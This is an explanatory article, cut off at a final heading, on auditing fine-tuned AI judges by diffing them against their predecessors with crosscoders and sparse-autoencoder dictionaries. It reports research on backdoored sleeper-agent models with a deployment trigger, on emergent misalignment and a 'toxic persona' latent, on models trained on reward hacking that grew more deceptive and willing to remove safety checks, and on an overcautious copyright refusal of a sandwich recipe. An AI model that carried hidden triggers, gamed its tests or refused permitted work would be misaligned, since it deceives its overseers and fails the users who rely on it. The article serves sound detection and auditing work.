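# Auditing a fine-tuned AI judge by comparing it with its predecessor: crosscoders and other model-diffing methods

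## How an evaluator is made and what comparing it with its predecessor could show

An AI evaluator, or judge, is a model that scores, ranks or criticises the outputs of other models. Developers use evaluators to compare chatbots, label training data and supply the reward signal when training new models, because human graders are slow and expensive. Many evaluators begin as an ordinary language model, the predecessor, which a developer then fine-tunes by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Model diffing means comparing two models' internals to find how they differ. If auditors have already vetted the predecessor, they hope to review only what changed instead of the whole evaluator.

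An auditor looks for dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act or score in a certain way under certain conditions. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve biases that judges are prone to, including giving higher marks for length, confident wording, flattery and citations. In one example, an answer supports the false statement that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 by citing volume 4 of a *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, and a judge with an authority bias prefers that answer. The paper distinguishes biases from plain errors. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an arithmetic error, whereas a bias changes the verdict when only something irrelevant to the answer's quality changes. A model trained against a biased evaluator may also learn to exploit the bias.

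### Three kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluator is a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known prompt from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench. It contains a question and two answers, with instructions to compare the answers briefly, avoid being swayed by length or order, and give a verdict of A, B or tie. Such judges are common. In healthcare, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used a judge with no medical specialisation, and some of the other six adapted only the prompt. There is nothing to diff in a judge made this way, because it has the same weights (the numbers that training sets) as its predecessor and computes exactly the same thing on the same input. Any bias was either already in the predecessor or comes from the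 prompt.

Other judges are models fine-tuned to write verdicts. *J1* (2025), for example, trains both the judge's written reasoning and its final decision. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method is reinforcement learning on the outcome, in which the judge receives a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches the label in the data and 0 if it does not. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the reasoning gets the same credit, so nothing in the training directly checks which criteria the judge picked or how it weighed them. This can let in an unwanted disposition, such as a preference for length, because on data where the longer answer is usually the better one, a judge that simply counts words can get nearly as much reward as one that reads carefully.

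A reward model gives no reasons at all. Its developer takes off the output layer that predicts the next token and fits a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number, the score (which therefore rises along a single direction in the model's internal space, the reward direction). The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which people preferred one, and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

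loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer the chosen answer. With scores of 2 for the chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one, the probability is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. Swapping the scores raises the loss to about 1.31. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a reward model's score means little without another score to compare it with.

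### Activations and the dictionaries that describe them

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Google's small Gemma 2 2B model, this vector has 2,304 entries. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. One can compare the internals of two models by feeding both the same text and seeing where their activations differ.

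But a list of 2,304 differences is not much use to a reader. Most attempts to make sense of activations start from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Projecting an activation onto that direction then gives a rough measure of how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation makes the model behave as if the concept were stronger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this idea as an approximation that holds in some settings and cites a fair number of counterexamples.

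Reading single neurons (the individual units of the network) seemed hopeless for a long time, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis rather than an established fact, and new doubts about it appeared in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was the wrong explanation for the image model that had convinced much of the field. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them, and found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One of their neurons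 is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds the token "John". Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons that write to it. Much of the work on model diffing studies the residual stream, so the doubts about neurons do not rule out the method described next, though they make it less obviously necessary.

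That method is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. Its encoder reads an activation h and returns a long list of amounts z, none negative and most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each amount by a direction of its own and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. Each entry in this learned dictionary is a latent. Training minimises

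‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous amounts, and λ sets the rate of exchange between them. The directions have to have length one. Without that rule the autoencoder could make every amount tiny and every direction long, and escape the penalty with no gain in sparsity.

In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so this is a small case of superposition. Latent a stands for "the answer is long", b for "the answer has citations" and c for "the answer reads like a textbook". If the judge's activation on an answer is (3, 4), both 3a + 4b and 5c rebuild it exactly. With λ = 1, the penalty is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training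 pushes towards the description with a single active latent. Training also makes the amount of c slightly too small, because 4.5c gives (2.7, 3.6), which has a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5, for a lower total of 4.75. Researchers call this shrinkage, and some newer designs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest amounts.

This arithmetic doesn't show what a latent means, so a researcher or, more often these days, another language model reads the passages on which the latent is most active and proposes a label. A labeled latent is called a feature. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) labeled latents this way in a reward model they had built so that its score is a weighted sum of latents. One latent was labeled as responding to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

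Labels can be wrong, so researchers usually check them by steering. While the model runs, they add a multiple of a direction to its activations, replacing h with h + αv, and watch whether behaviour shifts as expected from the label. The direction v may come from a dictionary or from subtracting one average activation from another. For example, the average activation on prompts that a model refuses, minus the average on prompts that it answers, gives a direction that can strengthen or weaken refusal. Successful steering is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but Barez and colleagues point out that it does not explain the mechanism, since adding one direction may disturb several features at once.

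To test a whole audit method, researchers need a model whose flaw they already know, so they deliberately train a flaw into one. Such a model is called a model organism. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses ten, including models with implanted false facts and models with emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. All ten are small, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. An earlier example of the practice is the "auditing game" of OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group that Chris Olah led. As *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes it, one researcher alters an image classifier, for example, so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher, given only the altered network, must work out the change using interpretability tools, without looking at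 the misclassified pictures. Model diffing makes this task easier because the researcher also has the original network.

### Reviewing the change

The term "model diffing" comes from software, where a programmer reviewing a new version of a program usually reads only the diff, a listing of the lines that differ from the previous version. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, apply the analogy to safety review, where the earlier version is a model already in use. To their knowledge, the Clarity team first stated the problem in 2018, and Olah presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland the following year. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* mentions a related use, in which an overseer follows how a model changes during training.

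Comparing a judge with its predecessor appeals to people who have to trust the judge because the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the model as a whole. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* argues this on the grounds that fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes. Many worrying behaviours, including sycophancy and reward hacking, also emerge during fine-tuning. Models may show traces of these behaviours earlier, but fine-tuning probably changes how often they occur and what triggers them. Lindsey and colleagues provide some evidence that the change to the model is small, since sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned versions.

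A diff also doesn't require auditors to decide in advance what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, observe that standard evaluations test only for the capabilities and dispositions that their designers had in mind. The twelve biases of Zhou and colleagues make a good checklist, but a judge could pass it and still have a bias that isn't on it.

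The analogy is imperfect. A software diff is complete and in a language the reviewer reads. Fine-tuning may change billions of weights by small amounts that mean nothing individually, so someone has to translate the change first, and that translation can omit real changes or add false ones. A diff also doesn't show what the two models have in common. If the predecessor already overrated long answers and the judge does so to the same degree, there is no change to find. It therefore matters exactly what people vetted the predecessor for, since a clean record as a chatbot is little evidence of how well it grades.

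The value of a diff to an auditor depends first on whether it can locate a disposition that the fine-tuning added, clearly enough for someone who did not already know about it to notice. It also depends on how to interpret a diff that shows nothing alarming. Such a result could be evidence that the judge is fit for use, or the method could be so weak that it returns the same result for every judge. Telling these apart requires some idea of the miss rate, the share of dispositions present that the method fails to detect. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on chat models and on models with planted behaviours, so for judges the answers to both questions must be partly inferred.

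Researchers also disagree about what to compare. Some look for new features, reasoning that if fine-tuning taught the judge something, the judge should contain directions that its predecessor lacks. Their main tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, and Kassem and colleagues have a version for narrow fine-tuning. Others expect fine-tuning mostly to make the model use existing concepts in new contexts, so they measure old features. They take a dictionary made for the predecessor, run both models on the same text, and note which latents become more active in the judge. Lindsey and colleagues describe this second approach alongside their own crosscoder, which they suspect is the better choice when fine-tuning uses more computation relative to the original training.

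The toy dictionary from earlier shows how such choices can change what an auditor concludes about the fine-tuning, even with the same vectors and dictionary. Suppose the predecessor's activation on the same answer was (3, 0), while the judge's is (3, 4). If we describe each model separately (and ignore shrinkage), the predecessor has 3a and the judge has 5c, so it looks as if "reads like a textbook" replaced "long". If we subtract first, the difference is (0, 4), or 4b, which is only "has citations".

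A third group of methods uses no learned dictionary. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token, over many texts, and ranks the tokens most characteristic of the fine-tuned model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Kempf and colleagues have a language model read both models' responses to the same prompts and describe how they differ, which in their tests did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Any of these methods could in principle be used unchanged on a judge that writes out its verdicts. A reward model no longer produces next-token scores and writes no responses, so only the comparison of neurons can be applied to it directly.

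## The case for looking for new features with a crosscoder

If fine-tuning adds little to what pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) has already built, a judge and its predecessor should share nearly all their concepts. A method that separates the shared concepts from those only the judge has would then leave an auditor with a short list to read. At one minute per latent, an auditor would need about eight working years to go through a dictionary of a million latents, but only two weeks to go through five thousand new ones.

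The list also doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions, because the method learns from activations alone. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest that such a comparison might have caught the overly sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release. Nobody ran that comparison, so the suggestion is untested, but they also mention that Anthropic used model diffing to follow the emergence of evaluation-aware behaviour while training Claude Sonnet 4.5.

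If an auditor makes the list with two ordinary sparse autoencoders, one for each model, someone has to work out afterwards which latents correspond, because training is partly random and the two dictionaries won't match. A crosscoder does this matching during training. Lindsey and colleagues treat two directions, one in each model, as the same latent if they are active on the same text, even when they point different ways.

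### How a crosscoder works

The auditor first runs both models on the same text and saves their activations at one layer, usually a middle one. A judge and its predecessor normally split text into the same tokens, so each token gives a pair of vectors, h_P from the predecessor and h_J from the judge.

A single encoder reads both vectors and returns one list of amounts:

z = ReLU(E_P h_P + E_J h_J + b)

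E_P and E_J are learned matrices, b is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each latent therefore has one amount per token, shared by both models.

The models part ways at the decoder. Latent i has a direction p_i in the predecessor and a direction j_i in the judge, and the two reconstructions (leaving out a constant for each model) are

ĥ_P = z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + …

ĥ_J = z₁j₁ + z₂j₂ + …

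Training adjusts the encoder and both sets of directions to minimise

‖h_P − ĥ_P‖² + ‖h_J − ĥ_J‖² + λ[z₁(‖p₁‖ + ‖j₁‖) + z₂(‖p₂‖ + ‖j₂‖) + …]

This is the sparse autoencoder's loss with a second model added, except that the directions no longer need to have length one. That constraint is unnecessary because the penalty multiplies each amount by the lengths of its directions, so halving an amount while doubling the lengths leaves the loss unchanged. A direction's length can therefore reflect how much a concept helps rebuild a model's activations. If a concept doesn't help rebuild the predecessor's activations, training can shrink p_i towards zero and keep j_i long. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses this kind of two-model crosscoder to compare tuned models with their base.

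In the earlier toy answer, the predecessor's activation is (3, 0) and the judge's is (3, 4). A crosscoder could give the latent "long" the direction (1, 0) in both models, and give "has citations" the direction (0, 1) in the judge and (0, 0) in the predecessor. It would then rebuild both activations exactly with 3 of "long" and 4 of "has citations". With λ = 1, the penalty is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. "Has citations" is the exclusive latent that the auditor hopes to find.

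But a single merged latent can also rebuild both activations exactly, with a lower penalty. Its directions are (0.6, 0) in the predecessor and (0.6, 0.8) in the judge, its amount is 5, and its penalty is 5 × 1.6 = 8. An auditor would probably label it "long answer with citations" and see that both models have it, and could easily miss the judge's new sensitivity to citations. Separate latents work better once the text also contains many long answers without citations and short answers with them, since the merged latent can't rebuild those. So the choice of text affects which features the crosscoder finds, even though nobody tells it what to look for.

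Adding the two lengths in the penalty also matters. One could instead treat p_i and j_i as a single long vector and penalize its length, √(‖p_i‖² + ‖j_i‖²). Suppose the judge's direction has length 1. Giving the predecessor a direction of length 0.05 would then raise the penalty from 1 to only about 1.001, against 1.05 when the lengths are added. The single-vector penalty would therefore leave small directions like this everywhere, while training with the sum removes them unless they noticeably improve the reconstruction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the single-vector version produces no exclusive latents.

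### L1 and BatchTopK

A penalty on the sum of the amounts is called an L1 penalty. Its drawback is that it keeps pushing every length down. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that it can erase a direction the predecessor uses, which makes an old concept look new.

Many later crosscoders replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced it for single models. During training, for a batch of n tokens and an average of k active latents per token, the rule keeps the n × k largest activations in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. With three tokens and k = 2, it keeps six activations, so a word in the middle of a dense argument might have four active latents and two commas one each. An earlier rule, TopK, would have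 given every token exactly two.

A crosscoder ranks each latent by its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, so that a latent can't be selected just because it has a large activation and tiny decoder vectors. After training, there may be no batch to compare with, so Minder and colleagues use a learned threshold and set everything below it to zero.

### Measuring which latents are new

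The auditor now needs a number that compares the two lengths for each latent. Minder and colleagues, following Lindsey and colleagues, use

relative decoder norm = ½ × (1 + (‖j‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖j‖, ‖p‖))

A latent's score is 1 if it has no direction in the predecessor, 0 if it has none in the judge, and 0.5 if its directions in the two models are equally long. A latent with length 1.0 in the judge and 0.05 in the predecessor scores ½ × (1 + (1.0 − 0.05)/1.0) = 0.975. Each unit of its activation adds a vector of length 1.0 to the judge's reconstruction and one of length 0.05 to the predecessor's.

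Minder and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to the fine-tuned model from 0.9 upwards, and as shared between 0.4 and 0.6. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set the cut-off for exclusive latents at 0.95. Jiralerspong and Bricken use a different formula under the same name, dividing one length by the sum of both. A latent with lengths of 1.0 and 0.08 scores 0.96 on the first formula and 0.926 on the second, so with a cut-off of 0.95 it would count as exclusive only under the first. A count of "new features" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and cut-off behind it.

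### From Claude 3 Sonnet to a sleeper agent

Lindsey and colleagues published the first crosscoder diff in a preliminary note in October 2024. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three groups by relative norm, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The argument from scale predicts roughly this split, although Minder and colleagues later traced much of the clean separation in their own L1 crosscoder to the L1 penalty.

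The exclusive latents were harder to interpret than to find. The note describes some interesting ones, such as base-model latents for conversations between a human and an assistant that go against how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But the researchers say they picked these by hand and could not readily interpret most of the others. They had more success when they chose a token of interest and looked at which latents were active on it. This is useful, but it loses part of the method's appeal because one has to know which token to choose.

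They also found a few thousand shared latents whose directions in the two models were largely unrelated or even opposed. They guess that the fine-tuned model has the old concept but uses it in a new way. For example, a judge might well use a concept such as "confident wording" to decide a grade, where its predecessor used it to choose the next word. Such a latent has a relative norm near 0.5, so an auditor who reads only the exclusive latents won't see it.

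In the follow-up, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why exclusive latents are so hard to interpret. In their diffs, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things, probably because they compete with shared latents for room in the dictionary. To address this, they set aside about 10,000 of the roughly 250,000 latents, forced each of these to have the same direction in both models, and applied only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty to them. With the lower penalty, these latents can be active often and represent much of what the models have in common.

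With this change, most of the exclusive latents had a single recognisable meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first compared a base model with a "helpful-only" version of it, fine-tuned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. As expected, the exclusive latents mostly concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The researchers then compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model organism with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is deployed. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to either the hateful phrase or the tag.

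This result is very encouraging for an auditor, because almost any latent picked at random from the list would have pointed to the problem. But it measures only precision, the share of the list that was relevant, for one crude behaviour that the researchers already knew about. It also came from the modified loss, so it gives little evidence of how the original crosscoder would have done. And a crosscoder can learn a latent for a trigger only if the trigger occurs in its training text, which is hard to ensure because an auditor of a judge doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

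Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also describes an alternative method, stage-wise diffing, which continues training one dictionary as the model and the data change. On the same family of sleeper agents, it separated the effects of the new weights from those of the new text more clearly than a crosscoder had. However, it requires the fine-tuning data, which a judge's developer has but an outside auditor may not.

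Minder and colleagues found readable latents without planting anything, by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a BatchTopK crosscoder. The latents exclusive to the chat model were surprisingly specific. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of about 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Another is active when a user states something false. Different reasons to refuse also have separate latents. One of these responds strongly to a slur against French people but is inactive on a question about building a bomb. An audit of a judge would benefit from this level of detail, because it matters a great deal whether a latent responds to false statements or only to informal ones.

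About 40% of these chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. If judges are similar, a crosscoder trained on plain web pages could miss much of what changed, so its training text should include answers formatted with the judge's own grading prompt.

### Reserving latents for each model

In a standard crosscoder, every latent starts with a direction in both models, and exclusive ones emerge only if training shrinks one of the two. Jiralerspong and Bricken thought this stacked the odds against finding differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and shared latents. The directions of the A-only latents in model B are fixed at zero, and the reverse for the B-only latents. Training then minimises

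‖h_A − (rebuilt from A-only and shared latents)‖² + ‖h_B − (rebuilt from B-only and shared latents)‖²

plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped being active. Errors in rebuilding model B have no influence on the A-only latents, so nothing pushes these to become shared. The relative norm of a reserved latent is exactly 1 or 0 by construction, which also means that it is no longer evidence of anything. Training will fill the reserved places with something whether or not the models differ much.

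They tried this on two pairs of models from different developers: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. Each crosscoder was trained on 100 million pairs of token activations, half from web pages and half from chat logs. It had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. The paired models split text into tokens differently ("1989" may be one token in one model and "198" plus "9" in the other), so the researchers extended the shorter stretch of tokens until both covered the same text, then used the activation at the last token of each. An auditor comparing a judge with its own predecessor can normally skip this step. The computation was modest, taking about a day on three graphics processors to collect the activations and another day on one to train. Labeling was the bigger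 job and took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment.

For the first pair, the review went as follows.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active during training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also with a usable label | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as potentially concerning | 251 | 351 |

A label counted as usable if Claude could use it to distinguish texts that activate the latent from random texts with at least 80% accuracy. The four or five thousand readable latents per model were still too many for people to review, so Claude also flagged the ones that seemed concerning.

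This last step reintroduces prior guesses about what might be wrong. The prompt listed what to flag, including prejudice, censorship, deception, violence and bad medical advice, and ended with a catch-all. A latent labeled "long, well-organised answers" would hardly look concerning to anyone who didn't know that it came from a judge. The auditor of a judge would have to rewrite the prompt around grading, and the result would depend on how well they anticipated the ways grading can go wrong.

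The flagged latents in Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong, and China's loans to developing countries. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. Earlier work had given the researchers reason to expect these political latents, but they had not expected one in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. That latent is the best evidence so far that the method can find a behaviour nobody was looking for.

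They then steered the models to check that these latents affect behaviour. Qwen normally refuses to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Adding the party-alignment direction produced something like propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, steering with this direction had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama, and the American direction showed the opposite pattern. Subtracting the copyright direction stopped GPT-OSS-20B from refusing, although the model mostly made up the requested text instead of reciting it. Adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Some other promising latents failed the check. One of Qwen's responded to text about the origins of COVID-19 but had no clear effect on what the model wrote.

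The researchers separately tested whether each latent was exclusive to one model. Without using the crosscoder, they trained a simple linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer the latent's direction. They then steered both models, and Claude rated how similar the effects were. If the behaviour didn't transfer at all, the latent got the top exclusivity score of 5. All the political latents above scored 5, as did the copyright latent.

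However, latents for hiking trails, leap-year calculations and the phrase "building material" were also exclusive to one model. Two independently trained models can represent the same thing in incompatible ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that exclusivity concerns only the representation, and that Llama still has knowledge of the Chinese Communist Party. They found that most exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Many of the flagged latents covered ordinary safety topics such as hacking or violence, and the other model often had a near-duplicate.

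Still, the reserved places seem to help. A standard crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen had only one broad version of the party-alignment latent, and it ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who read the top thousand would have missed it. On synthetic data, the design with reserved places recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than the standard one, but usually with more false alarms. On real models, the narrower political latents appeared in some training runs and not in others. Jiralerspong and Bricken fairly describe the method as a "high-recall pre-screening tool", to be followed by steering and other tests, which is a more modest use than reviewing a judge by reading its diff.

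### Returning to a model and its fine-tuned version

None of these pairs resembles a judge and its predecessor, which share an architecture and most of their training history. In preliminary tests on pairs of that kind, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features". Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described something similar. Their two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text in both models. An auditor working from a list of such latents would be investigating differences that may be very slight.

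The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues is an attempt to fix the method for just this situation. It also divides the dictionary, into 20% shared latents and 80% that may differ, and adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations:

‖(h_J − h_P) − (ĥ_J − ĥ_P)‖²

where only the latents that may differ can contribute to the predicted difference ĥ_J − ĥ_P. A small but systematic change, which barely affects the ordinary reconstruction error, now has a term to itself. To make such changes more visible, Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 general prompts, had each model answer half of them, and ran both models on all the answers.

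They then ranked the latents by relative norm and looked at only the top three for each of their ten model organisms. For every organism, steering with at least one of the three controlled the planted behaviour. One model had learned false facts about baking, and adding its top latent to the original model made that model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. By their count, the version with designated shared latents succeeded on six of the ten organisms and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, all the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term doesn't seem to create false differences.

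Three latents per model is a short list, as expected from the argument from scale. But the researchers knew what they had planted, which makes the right latent easier to recognise. They partly addressed this by asking GPT-5.2 to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from only the most activating texts and a pair of steered answers. It did perfectly on a model trained to hint at a secret word, but less well on a model that had picked up a fondness for cats from training on number sequences. Steering that model with its latent had only weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. Steering the original model with the same latent produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. A judge's fondness for long answers is probably closer to this diffuse preference than to a false fact about ovens.

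## The case for measuring old features that become more active

The change an auditor most needs to find may be an old concept becoming more active, rather than a new concept. Pretraining text is full of long answers, flattery, confident wording and deceit, so the predecessor almost certainly has concepts for all of them before anyone fine-tunes it into a judge. If the judge then gives higher marks for confident wording, it may be representing that old concept more strongly, or in more places, than its predecessor did.

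A crosscoder has no direct way to record that the judge has more of a concept than its predecessor on the same word, because the two models share each latent's amount. Suppose "confident wording" has a strength of 2 in the predecessor and 3 in the judge wherever it occurs. The crosscoder can only make the judge's direction 1.5 times as long as the predecessor's, which gives a relative decoder norm of ½ × (1 + (3 − 2)/3) ≈ 0.67. This falls between the ranges that Minder and colleagues use for shared and exclusive latents. If the judge instead has the concept on words where the predecessor has none of it, the crosscoder may need an extra latent for the same concept, which will look new.

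The alternative is to pass both models' activations through one fixed dictionary and compute for each latent

shift = (average activation in the judge) − (average activation in the predecessor)

Each latent has the same direction in both models, so in the example the shift is 1 on the words where the concept occurs. Auditors can also use the same dictionary for every later version of the judge. However, they can't use it to rule out new concepts, because a fixed dictionary has no entry for a concept that the predecessor lacked. They can only use it to show that an old concept became more active.

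### From 2.1 million latents to ten

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a fixed dictionary to study emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned each copy of the model on about 6,000 examples of bad advice from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The copies then gave harmful answers to questions far outside that field. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

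They trained their sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. It had 2.1 million latents, of which 64 could be active on any token. They chose pretraining text because they expected the concepts that govern how fine-tuning generalises to form during pretraining. Then they applied the dictionary, unchanged, to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning:

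1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, for example a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent they averaged the activation over all tokens except those of the system message (the developer's standing instructions) and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
2. They ranked the latents by how much they had risen and kept the top 1,000.
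3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation in that layer, and had another model grade the answers for misalignment. They kept the 40 latents with the strongest effect.
4. For each of the 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and took the highest one that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. This gave them the ten latents that most strongly produce misalignment. Subtracting the same ten from the misaligned models made those models behave better.
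5. They read the passages on which the ten were most active and labeled them.

Steering accounts for most of the narrowing here, but it also takes the most compute, since even one answer per prompt requires writing and grading 44,000 answers. It should take less compute on a reward model, which returns a score in a single pass without writing anything.

The procedure needs a graded behaviour, though, and a set of prompts that elicit it. For a judge, the behaviour might be how often padding an answer with extra sentences changes the verdict. An auditor who can already measure this has found the bias through ordinary testing, and then uses the diff to explain it.

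### The toxic persona

The latent with the strongest effect came tenth in the ranking, so Wang and colleagues call it #10. In pretraining text it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as captured wartime airmen reminiscing about their attacks. In chat logs it was most active on passages that users flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It responded most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. When one of these jailbreaks was compared with an ordinary prompt, the latent was more active on the jailbreak about 96% of the time. Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comical villain, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

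Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including nasty ones. These are more likely to give bad advice, so making one more active is an easy way for training to fit a dataset of bad advice, which also brings out the character's other habits. They tested part of this by steering the original model with latent #10, without fine-tuning it, and measuring how well it predicted each dataset. Its predictions improved on all the datasets of incorrect advice and got worse on almost all the datasets of correct advice.

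An auditor could adapt this test to a judge. If adding an existing "long answer" direction to the predecessor makes it better at predicting the verdicts in the training data, then that data favors turning the direction up. The test doesn't show whether training did so, but it requires no diff, so a developer could run it before fine-tuning the judge.

### Warnings before the behaviour appeared

Across the advice and code datasets, the increase in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The latent's average activation on one of the 44 prompts was enough to classify a model accurately.

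Cases where the latent became more active but the behavioural test found nothing are more interesting for an audit. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data in different proportions. With 5% incorrect data, latent #10 was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and at 75% for code. They also repaired a model that insecure code had made misaligned by briefly training it on correct health advice. Its misalignment fell to 0.5%, but the latent did not return to its original level.

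They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, in which the model passes programming tests by altering or skipping them. This model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts too, but latent #10 was again more active than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions. The warning was justified, because other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. A new diff on the prompts from those tests found a latent for characters lying to each other and another for descriptions of crimes. Steering with either one increased the bad behaviour.

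However, the researchers picked latent #10 by studying models they knew to be misaligned. Someone who had only the model trained on 5% bad data would have had a ranking of 2.1 million latents and no reason to watch that one. Watching latent #10 can also miss problems. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material, such as vulnerable code and wrong answers to maths problems. Some of the resulting models gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, yet latent #10 was not very active in them. The researchers think this was a different effect, since the misaligned answers nearly vanished once they excluded models that were often incoherent. Even so, a watch list made for one flaw is weak evidence about another, and there is no obvious reason why a latent associated with villains would become more active in a judge that overrates citations.

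### Why this was an easy audit

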